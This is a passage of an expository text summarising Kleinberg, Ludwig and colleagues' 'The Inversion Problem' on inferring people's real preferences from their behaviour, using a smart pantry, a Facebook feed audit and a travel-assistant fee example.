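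In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that this step deserves as much attention as prediction. They imagine a smart pantry that learns to reorder whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and so buys only small bags, but the pantry orders larger and larger ones. They also describe an audit of Facebook, which found that the main feed gave lower ranks to posts from friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued those posts equally. The audit found no such pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately.

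They propose comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour, surveying a small sample of people about what they want, and applying the findings to everyone else. This also rests on a normative assumption, that a preference is what someone would choose with more deliberation. They don't expect the inference to be perfect. A pantry that ordered fruit and vegetables as usual but treated the person's desire for crisps as uncertain would already be an improvement. Similarly, the travel assistant could mention the £45 charge before the person pays. That would save £15 for someone who had overlooked it, and would take everyone else a few seconds to read.
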